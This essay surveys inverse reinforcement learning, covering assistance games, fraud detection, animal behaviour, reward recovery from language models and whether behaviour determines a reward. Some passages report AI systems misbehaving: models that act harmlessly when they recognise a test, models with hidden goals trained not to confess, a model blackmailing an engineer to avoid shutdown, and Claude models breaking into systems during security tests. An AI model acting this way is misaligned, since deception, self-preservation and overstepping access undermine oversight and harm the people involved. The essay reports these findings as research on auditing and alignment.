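AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 66 actions, while an assistant fine-tuned to imitate experts saved only four. However, the fine-tuned assistant learned from just nine sessions of expert help, and more examples might have improved it. The team did not test RLHF, which is hard to apply here because people can't easily judge a single step to the left or right.

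Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

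### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The assistant would talk to a simulated user who has a task in mind, and a second language model, which also knows the task, would judge the result. RLHF can reward an answer that only looks good to the person rating it. In the proposed game, fooling the user would earn no reward, although the assistant might still learn to fool the judge. Asking a useful question could lead to a reward several messages later.

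*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies part of this idea in a method called REVOIR, which describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and uses an assistance game to decide when an agent should ask for clarification. The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated users who differed from the agent's model of a user. This is a fairer test than using simulated users who match the model exactly, although real users may differ from it in other ways.

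Other work from 2026 is more theoretical. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identify games in which a person can reveal the goal with a single well-chosen action, and demonstrate this with a simple block-building task. If the person acts only to complete the task, the machine may be unable to tell some goals apart. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated games. In 2024 Russell said that assistance games were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT, and these studies don't yet close the gap.

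### Learning one goal and learning human values

Designers of an assistance game don't have to specify a person's goal, but they still have to specify the range of goals the person might have. The Minecraft assistant had to infer which house someone wanted, but its designers had already decided that only correct blocks mattered. Someone who enjoys building might not want an assistant to place a quarter of the blocks. The reward omits that enjoyment, just as the boat's score omitted finishing the race.

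That range is manageable for a house or a coding task. Russell's argument is about systems whose actions could affect almost anything people value, and he lists several problems that did not arise in the Minecraft experiment. People's preferences conflict. They also change over time, so a machine could make its job easier by changing what people want. People also act against their own preferences, as when a chess player who wants to win makes a losing move. Researchers have proved that nobody can infer people's values from their behaviour without making assumptions about how rational they are.

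*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, then people have no single reward function for a machine to infer. A machine can be unsure which reward function a person has and still assume that they have one. The objection matters less for a single task, where a person can usually say whether the result is what they wanted.

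Russell's best answer is that a machine can be safe without learning all human values, whether from behaviour or from written principles. If it is unsure whether people care about something, it can leave that thing alone or ask. This is a sensible way to handle gaps in the machine's knowledge, but it protects something only if the machine's model includes the possibility that people care about it.

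## The view that it can reveal the goals of other agents

Russell wants machines to infer people's goals in order to help them. A fraud investigator, a biologist or a safety tester may want to know what an agent is pursuing without wanting to help or copy it. IRL could matter for future AI as a tool for finding this out, especially if it can show what an AI system is trying to do.

Inferring an agent's goals requires a reward that is correct and that a person can read, whereas imitation only requires one that produces good behaviour. For example, Google's model assigned a large reward to the gated road in Nottingham. This improved the suggested routes, but an investigator would be wrong to interpret it as a preference for that road.

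Suppose a chatbot's answers become both shorter and politer after training. A reward for brevity and a reward for politeness might reproduce those answers equally well. Either is enough for someone who wants to copy the chatbot, but an auditor who picks the wrong one will mispredict what the chatbot does when a user asks for a long answer.

### Payment fraud

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies IRL to records from the payment company Ant International, covering about 1.29 million users and 26 million payments. The demonstrations are payment histories that ended in fraud.

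The state is a user's past payments and their outcomes, such as success or rejection. The action is the next payment, which includes a card, a device, an amount and a waiting time. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so an analyst can see which habits raise a payment's score. Some features combine an action with the outcome before it. For example, one feature equals 1 when a user switches cards but keeps the same device right after the system rejects a payment as risky. A simulated fraudster chooses from 64 candidate payments at each step, and training adjusts the feature weights as in maximum entropy IRL.

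The team then replayed real histories and looked for runs of payments that scored above the average of their candidates. One run was a series of rapid retries on several cards for a fixed amount, then more retries for a lower fixed amount. The team had learned the reward only from fraud, so it couldn't show whether honest customers did the same when a card failed. To check, they turned the pattern into an exact rule and counted matches in separate data. The rule matched 35 of 885 histories that ended in fraud (4.0%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.2%).

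Such a rule can help an analyst decide where to look, but it misses 96% of the fraud. It would also raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic, where fraud is rarer than in this sample. If one history in 100 ended in fraud, only about 14% of the matches would be fraudulent.

He and colleagues also report a 30-day live test of a different use of the method, in which the simulated fraudster generated extra training examples for two of the company's fraud detectors. The 2% of payments that each detector ranked as riskiest then included 43.9% and 44.6% of all fraud, up from 40.7% and 41.8%. The company detected 393 more fraudulent payments and avoided $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment.

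Better detection shows that the simulated strategy is useful, but not that the inferred reward describes what fraudsters want, which nobody could check by asking them. Behaviour cloning produced more realistic payment sequences than IRL on four of five measures. IRL was better at reproducing how fraudsters changed cards and devices from one outcome to the next, and its examples improved the company's main detector more than those from cloning.

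### Worms on a temperature gradient

Biologists cannot ask animals about their goals, but they can sometimes set the goal themselves. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the worm *C. elegans*, which seeks the temperature at which it grew up with plenty of food. They raised worms at 20°C, placed 80 to 150 at a time on a plate with a temperature gradient, and tracked them for an hour.

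The three plates ran from 14 to 20°C, from 17 to 23°C and from 20 to 26°C. On the coolest plate, a worm that wanted 20°C and a worm that liked warmth would both head for the warm end. The warmest plate distinguishes the two, because only a worm that wanted 20°C would head for the cool end.

The model describes a worm's situation by the temperature and how fast it is changing, and allows for a moving worm's tendency to keep going in the same direction. The probability of each next state is proportional to the chance that the worm would drift there anyway, multiplied by exp(v), where v is the state's value. If a worm would drift into two states equally often but enters one three times as often as the other, that state's value is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers estimated v for each combination of temperature and rate of change, then calculated the reward from those values.

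The value was highest at a steady 20°C, the temperature the researchers had chosen. Below 20°C the worms favoured warming, and above it they favoured cooling. Several checks supported this result:

- A model that used only temperature predicted held-out movements significantly worse than one that also used its rate of change.
- The pattern was stronger in the real data than in 1,000 shuffled versions.
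- For worms that had starved at 20°C, that temperature had a lower value than those around it.
- In worms without the AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature, the inferred strategy no longer depended on the rate of change.

These checks are much stronger evidence than a good fit to past behaviour. However, the researchers already knew what the worms were seeking and had chosen to model temperature.

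Animals with more complicated lives may not have a single goal. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, give the example of a mouse that rushes towards food when hungry and then looks for a quiet place to rest. Their method infers several rewards and the times when the animal switches between them. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, found that mice hunting crickets switched among a small set of objectives. Their models also predicted actions that had not been used to fit them.

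### Recovering a language model's training objective

Researchers can set a language model's goal by training it on a known reward. They can then infer a reward from its outputs and compare the two. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this in four steps:

1. They used RLHF methods to train a small language model, with a toxicity classifier as the reward in place of human judgements. Less toxic text earned more.

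2. They collected outputs from the model before and after this training.

3. They fitted a reward that scored the later outputs higher than the earlier ones.

4. They tested the recovered reward on new comments and used it to train the original model again.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to larger models and a second objective, helpfulness. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover five reward models. The three studies measured success differently, so the percentages in this table are not directly comparable.

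| Study | Language models | Known reward | Success of the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Two, with 70 and 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | Classified 84% and 89% of comments correctly |
| Bou, Patel and colleagues | Seven, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Toxicity classifier, helpfulness model | With the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models, preferred the trained model's output in 75% and 77% of pairs for toxicity, and about 73% for helpfulness |
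| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters | Five reward models | Agreed with the known reward on 84–88% of pairs |

The 89% accuracy in the first row is slightly higher than that of the classifier used as the true reward, so the recovered reward is a good toxicity detector but not an exact copy of the original. The training data also paired a non-toxic output with a toxic one in each example, so the researchers had already identified the property they hoped to recover.

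Training on the recovered reward gave mixed evidence. In the smaller model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. In the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%. But the true reward had barely reduced toxic outputs in the larger model, so matching it was an easy test.

Beigi and colleagues compared the recovered and known rewards more directly. They trained a network to pick the trained model's answer out of a set that also contained four answers from the original model. The network's scores ranked answers much as the known rewards did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. The team then trained the original model on these scores. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the first trained model 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

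The researchers also tried to make the reward readable. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into separate features, to split each score into a sum of contributions from these features. GPT-4o then described the text that activated each suspicious feature. In a model with a bias towards long answers, the method found 22 suspicious features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In an over-cautious model, penalising the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused about as many harmful ones.

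This is the most useful of the three results for an auditor because the diagnosis led to a repair. However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so someone must already know what the fault looks like.

### Objections to using IRL as an auditing tool

All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and Bou, Patel and colleagues studied continuations of only about 20 tokens. Size may not be the main obstacle to applying the method to advanced AI, since the toxicity reward they recovered became more accurate as the models grew.

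A model may have no stable reward to recover. In these experiments, one existed because the researchers had just trained the model on it. The formula in *IR³* would produce a reward even if the model had none because, like the token rewards of Li and colleagues, it only compares probabilities under two versions of a model, so a model that had merely picked up a verbal habit would seem to value that habit. Beigi and colleagues accept that they may not recover the exact training reward and aim only to explain the change in behaviour.

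As the animal studies suggest, an auditor could respond by inferring several rewards and when the agent switches between them. But a model with more rewards can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so the auditor should not trust it until it has correctly predicted behaviour in new situations.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it acts like a harmless model throughout the test, the auditor will infer a harmless model's reward, and more data of the same kind will only make the auditor more confident in that result. Auditors could instead study records of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, but this would not help with a goal that the model pursues only in rare circumstances.

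Finally, several rewards may fit the same behaviour equally well, a problem mathematicians have studied in detail. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards that classified comments about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a task. That makes sense for training a new model, but an auditor wants to know which reward describes the existing one.

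Bou, Patel and colleagues respond by reporting a range of plausible rewards instead of one. In one test, they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. The spread of plausible rewards scored 0.86–0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63–0.71 for the average reward and below 0.6 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. The spread can therefore warn an auditor that a reward is unreliable for an unfamiliar input.

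A narrow range can still be wrong. Five rounds of updating made the range much narrower than one round did, but accuracy on pairs was 75.2% after five rounds and 76.0% after one. The range also includes only weighted sums of features that the researchers chose in advance, so it cannot contain a goal that those features can't express. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs that the recovered reward misjudges or scores almost equally.

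A better remedy, from the worm experiment, is to create situations where the candidate rewards predict different behaviour. For example, an auditor who cannot tell whether a chatbot values brevity or politeness can ask for a long, polite answer. This method can only distinguish between explanations the auditor has thought of.

### A test with hidden goals

The best evidence for IRL as an auditing tool would be auditors using it to recover a planted goal they did not know about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models suitable for this test, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

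An investigator program based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best of the 13 sets of tools tested, none of which used IRL, raised this to 58.0%.

An IRL method would demonstrate its value by beating that figure or by finding behaviours that the other tools miss. Researchers should not choose its features with the answer in mind. The test should also include models with nothing planted, because IRL returns a reward for every model and could raise false alarms. None of the three language model studies meets this standard, because the researchers knew which objective or fault they were looking for.

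The *AuditBench* results also suggest where IRL might fit into an audit. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, which implies that getting a hidden behaviour to appear is much of the difficulty. IRL can explain behaviour only after someone has collected it, so it would probably work best on these tools' outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence but the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A readable reward might help with that. The most informative test would use models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, because even the best existing tools helped little with them.

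## The view that other training methods have made it unnecessary

Sceptics of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) think that developers now have good ways to train a model towards the goals they choose without inferring a reward from anyone's behaviour. Auditors are in a different position, because they haven't been told the model's goals and have to infer them. The sceptics' argument is against IRL in the narrow sense, and it doesn't rule out reward models fitted to people's comparisons.

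### Imitation first, then practice in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate web text, then chose the text more carefully and paid people to write expert examples. Since 2024 they have added reinforcement learning on problems whose results can be scored. Vedder writes that most training compute now goes into this last stage.

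Vedder thinks the last stage, reinforcement learning, was necessary because imitation has two faults. A confident guess usually looks more like the right answer than an admission of ignorance does, so a model trained to predict text learns to guess. The model also learns only by watching, which leaves it confused about causes. Early chatbots, for example, treated their own earlier false statements as evidence that those statements were true. Reinforcement learning reduces both faults, because a model that asserts something false and can't recover from it gets a low score. Supporters of IRL also complain that copying is fragile, but Vedder's remedy is practice on a scored task, with no inferred reward.

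For robots, the first stage would use first-person video and recordings of people operating robots remotely. Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra, the first publicly released model trained on both, can control robots on basic tasks without further training. The second stage would take place in simulators built from real scenes. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes such a system, which turns one physical task into many simulated versions.

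*Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) describes research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and others in which coding agents set up the simulation and write the reward function without any demonstrations. If a robot arm fails to drop a syringe into a disposal box, the agent can change the box or rewrite the reward and try again.

For robots, though, the second stage is still mostly a forecast. Vedder himself says the field's last research problem is making reinforcement learning work for robotics. Companies still rely on imitation, with people stepping in to correct the robot's mistakes.

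Simulators also suit some tasks much better than others. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, compares walking with hammering. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without any changes. Hammering is harder to simulate because the hammer, unlike the floor, shifts during the task, and a small error in the simulated forces can produce a technique that fails in reality. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned only by trial and error held the hammer awkwardly, while one that also learned from human demonstrations held it better. Lee adds that nobody can simulate the behaviour of people and animals well enough, so much of the work that people do cannot be practised in simulation.

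### Rewards that a program can check

The sceptics have their best evidence in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. A common form of this training works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.

2. A program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on the code or by passing a proof to Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.

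3. Training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely, and the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each incorrect one for −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally before this training starts, and it reaches that level by imitation.

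No step requires anyone to work out what a good mathematician is trying to achieve. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major recent gains in capability to companies using more compute for reinforcement learning. Lee points out that language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years ago and have now solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

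Many tasks can't be checked automatically, and the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a check isn't enough unless the task is also repeatable. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of the same software. A program could easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept trying the same purchase. Developers can get around this by building copies of popular websites, but they can't copy a court case, an election or a new business, where the result may take years to arrive and nobody can replay events with one decision changed.

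The essay's solution is for models to keep learning after their release. Its example is Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. This is much simpler than IRL, because the model only predicts acceptance and doesn't plan ahead. But the training signal comes from what people do, even though the developers could have trained the model on automatic tests alone.

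### Short hand-written rewards for driving

Baidu's engineers had trouble balancing all the terms of a hand-written driving reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, avoided the problem by writing only the part that concerns safety and leaving the rest to imitation. Their reward has two terms:

- The collision term is zero if the car stays at least a metre from every other vehicle. Otherwise, it is the distance in metres minus 1, so passing 40 centimetres from another car costs 0.6.

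- The off-road term is zero if the car stays at least a metre inside the edge of the road. The penalty grows as the car moves closer to the edge or over it, up to a maximum of 2.

Training maximises the expected total of this reward plus the log-probability of the human driver's actions, multiplied by a weight λ. In ordinary traffic, the car learns to drive as people do because the recordings contain many similar situations. The reward has more influence in rare, dangerous situations, where the car has few examples to learn from.

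The researchers, most of whom worked at Waymo, used data from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They tested the methods in simulation on ten-second scenes and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than imitation alone and 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone. It also did better than a variant of Ho and Ermon's classifier method, especially in difficult scenes. The car trained by reinforcement learning alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

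This is good evidence that a simple reward can correct the main weakness of imitation. The comparison is somewhat generous to the reward, however, because the reward penalises exactly the events the test counts as failures. In addition, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they never reacted to the car.

Later work needs even less human input. *CaRL* (2025) found that a simple driving reward outperformed a complex one once each training update used 1,024 samples instead of 256. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained simulated cars by having them drive among copies of themselves, using a minimal reward for reaching a destination safely and 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much human driving data, or about 1,250 hours, which is close to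 what Motional used to retrain the scorer in TreeIRL. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. *SimWAM* (2026) also adds a task reward after imitation, and lists several other recent driving systems that do the same.

Short reward functions omit some of what designers want, and a capable learner exploits the omissions. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), cars trained in a similar way exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. An engineer who notices the problem can add a term for stop signs, but it is harder to write down how people negotiate a merge or signal that they are giving way. Cornelisse and colleagues included the half hour of human driving for this reason. Cars that practise only with each other can develop conventions that work well among themselves but are incompatible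 with human drivers.

*SPACeR* (2025) tackles the same problem by training a large model on recorded driving and giving the learner an extra reward for behaving as that model predicts. Because the extra reward comes from demonstrations, the method fits the narrow definition of IRL, though the sceptics could also count it as reinforcement learning with a convenient addition to the reward.

### Scoring progress from video

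Programs can rarely check what has happened to real objects. Robot builders increasingly use models that estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise in the estimate can serve as a reward. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, distinguish this from IRL, which infers a reward that explains what a demonstrator did. A progress model scores the state of the task directly, so a robot can earn a high score by a method that no human used.

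Wang and colleagues trained their model on 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. People marked when each stage began and ended and when the robot made a mistake, such as dropping a bottle. Software turned these marks into a target score for every frame. For example, a stage might take the score from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, with the robot fumbling between frames 40 and 60. The target rises to 0.35 by frame 40, falls to 0.30 by frame 60, and then climbs twice as fast as before to reach 0.50 at the end of the stage. On the parcel task, the model's estimates were more accurate than those of the best earlier method.

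Other teams want one model that can score any task. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from the token probabilities of a general video-language model, with no training on the task, and tests these estimates on 130 real manipulation tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) compared how well 22 models score videos of real robots. A specially trained model with 8 billion parameters beat much larger general ones. More accurate scores also led to better reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots.

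The same study calls reward modelling a key bottleneck for real-world reinforcement learning, because even small scoring mistakes can noticeably harm what the robot learns. The general models did much worse with some robots and scenes than with others. *Yuheng* (2026) notes that earlier methods, which compared images with a goal or a description, became less reliable when the camera angle, lighting or robot changed. Wang and colleagues add that models trained on elapsed time can mistake the passing of time for progress on the task.

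More accurate scores would fix these faults, but a progress score would still cover only part of what people want. It can show that a parcel has been turned over without showing whether the robot was too rough with it. Someone could label roughness as a mistake, as Wang and colleagues did with drops, but would then have to decide how much speed to give up for a gentler grip. Human handlers make that trade-off whenever they pick something up, and recordings of their work contain information about it.

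### Written principles

For language models, the sceptics can point to the even more direct method of writing the principles down and training the model on them. Anthropic does this with a document called Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on what makes such training work.

Researchers tested models in fictional situations where an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of these tests. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3%.

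This is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach values through demonstrations. The AI refused the temptation in both sets of examples, and the improvement came from the explanations. A method that recorded only the choice to refuse would therefore have inferred much the same reward from either set. Choosing the examples with the reward model from RLHF also failed to help, and worked even less well than the filter that left the rate at 15%. Kutasov and colleagues think this reward model was a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in such situations.

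Training on examples less like the test worked even better. In one dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, the same result as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

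In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt, which trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two versions scored similarly in realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it shows that training on such documents doesn't always help. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

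Poor generalisation undermines the claim that written principles have solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning, and that developers still need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. Developers who write principles therefore still have to specify or learn a reward. Poor generalisation doesn't by itself favour IRL, though, because IRL's rewards can also fail in new places, as Google found when it applied Barcelona's road preferences in Syracuse.

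### What language models already know about people

Written principles work partly because language models are trained on so much text. A model trained on novels, court judgments, complaints and advice columns can predict that people don't want a boat to catch fire, without any data on how people drive boats. On this argument, Russell's worry about objectives that leave things out is much less serious, because the model can fill the gaps from general knowledge, and little would be left to infer from behaviour.

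The quality of current models gives the argument some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says that most current language models are fairly well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a typical person would want, though he says it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

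A model may learn what people value and still act against it. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but goes ahead because the stakes are high. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" among the causes. Inferring a better reward would not solve this problem on its own, because a developer must still train a system to act on that reward, and the training can go wrong in the same ways.

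A stronger reply is that text records what people say, which can differ from what they do. Drivers may say that they always take the fastest route but avoid a difficult junction every morning. Behaviour is not always the better guide to what people want, since the viewers in Bao's study watched far more short drama than they had planned to. But someone who has only the text can't detect when people's words and behaviour differ.

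Text is also mostly about people in general, and a model would not have learned about the gated road in Nottingham from it. A language model's guess about local habits may be a sensible starting point, but recorded trips can correct it.

### Where only behaviour is available

The sceptical case is weakest for tasks that people are recorded doing every day, by cameras or GPS receivers, but that no program can check and nobody can describe precisely. Route choice is the clearest example. A program can check that a route reaches its destination, but few drivers could put numbers on everything else that matters to them.

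Driving among other people is similar. Collisions are easy to check for, but the right moment to edge into a queue of traffic depends on what other drivers expect. Skilled handwork is probably similar, because people who fold clothes or handle fragile goods can't easily say how hard they press. Recordings of handwork are less complete, however, because video shows how a hand moves but not how hard it presses.

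Economists and biologists have a different reason to keep using IRL. They want to estimate what people or animals value, but the alternatives that sceptics propose only produce systems that perform tasks.

However, recorded behaviour can be used to build machines without IRL. Cornelisse and colleagues used their half hour of human driving as examples to imitate, alongside a short written reward, and never inferred what the drivers wanted. Supporters of IRL have to show that inferring a reward from the same recordings would have produced a better driver.

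## Whether behaviour can determine a single reward

Inferring what drivers want can improve on copying them only if the inferred reward is close enough to the real one. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour equally well, and more data of the same kind doesn't narrow them down. This ambiguity remains even when people choose exactly as the method assumes. When they don't, a researcher also has to separate their aims from their mistakes.

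Adding the same amount to every reward is harmless in a task that goes on indefinitely. The troublesome ambiguity is over which step of a task earns the reward, such as setting off towards a café or arriving there.

### Why different rewards produce the same behaviour

Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

The term γE[h(s′)] is added to the reward at one step, and h(s′) is subtracted at the next. The subtraction is discounted by γ, so on average the two amounts cancel. Over a whole task, only −h for the starting state is left, which is the same whatever the agent does.

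The maximum entropy equations give the same result. Suppose the new value of each state is V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). Then:

Q′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, h(s). The log-sum of these Q′ values is V(s) − h(s), which confirms the starting guess. The choice probabilities depend only on Q − V, so h cancels.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed this change, known as reward shaping, in 1999. Engineers use it to speed up training, because a well-chosen h gives a program earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. In IRL, this means that an observer can't tell from demonstrations whether the reward is r or r′.

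One member of this family sets h to the value function V. The new reward is then r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals Q(s,a) − V(s), or log π(a|s). A researcher can therefore compute this reward by recording how often people take each action and taking logarithms. If drivers turn left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, a left turn earns −0.22 and a right turn earns −1.61. This reward reproduces their behaviour exactly but adds no information about why they turn left. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model implies a reward of this kind.

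*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that shaping is the only source of ambiguity when a Boltzmann-rational agent acts in one known environment. For every way of assigning values to the states, exactly one reward fits the behaviour. By the paper's counting argument, an environment with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free.

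### A café, a gym and a dead end

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 comes to a junction where one road leads to a café and the other to a gym. Under a reward function we will call the café reward, the agent receives 10 on the next step if it takes the café road and 8 if it takes the gym road. The café road is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the gym road is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent prefers the café road.

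If h is 10 at the café and 0 everywhere else, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for taking the café road and subtracts 10 from the reward at the café. The result, the road reward, is 9 for taking the road and 0 on arrival, as if the agent enjoyed the drive and didn't care about coffee. A Boltzmann-rational agent would choose the café road 86% of the time under both the original reward and the road reward.

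This table shows what happens when circumstances change. The gym road is worth 7.2 throughout.

| Situation | Value of the café road under the café reward | Value of the café road under the road reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original map | 9 | 9 |
| A charge of 3 for using the café road | 6 | 6 |
| Café road diverted to a worthless dead end | 0 | 9 |

The ambiguity does no harm when the city introduces the charge, because both rewards lead to the same prediction, that the agent will now prefer the gym. The same holds for any change that adds known amounts to the rewards without changing the effects of actions. Rawat and Rust cite proofs by economists that important classes of prediction are the same whichever of the possible rewards is used.

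The diversion changes where an action leads, and the two rewards then lead to very different behaviour. Fewer than one agent in 1,000 would take the dead end under the café reward, while 86% still would under the road reward. A robot trained on the road reward would drive past the turning for the gym to reach a place where there is nothing to do. Its designers could not have detected this problem from data on the original map, however much they collected.

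### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each of several kinds of data would leave unknown about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. The table gives their main results for rewards that depend on the state and the action.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
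|---|---|
| Choices of someone who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational person | Shaping, and rewards in states that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts at a task | Shaping with the same h at every starting state, and rewards in states that nobody can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of complete attempts | All of the above for noisy comparisons, the overall scale, and possibly more |
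| Noisy comparisons of attempts of any length, including single steps | Nothing that could affect behaviour |

Noisy answers can be more informative than perfect ones, because how often people disagree shows how strongly they prefer one option. If 90% of answers favour A over B, the Boltzmann formula puts A's reward 2.2 above B's. If only 60% favour A, the difference is 0.4. Someone who never erred would choose A every time in both cases. But this advantage depends on errors following the formula exactly, and on the researcher asking about each pair many times.

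Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all these sources are good enough for computing the best policy in the environment where the data came from. The exception is error-free comparisons. They might establish that a person prefers a café to a gym and a gym to a dead end, but not whether the person would choose the gym over a coin toss between the café and the dead end. Planning with uncertain outcomes requires this information.

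Transfer to a changed environment is much harder. The problem is worst when a reward can also depend on the state that an action leads to, as many do in practice. Suppose a road leads to the café half the time and to the dead end otherwise. A reward of 10 at the café and 0 at the dead end has the same average as the reverse, so both fit the driver's choices. If the road then always leads to the dead end, it is worth 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with rewards of this type, the data do not constrain the average reward of any action whose effects have changed.

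Combining two kinds of data helps when each rules out rewards that the other allows. However, most kinds of data from a single environment fail to rule out similar sets of rewards. Researchers therefore have to add an assumption, use data from another environment, or accept that they don't know which reward is right.

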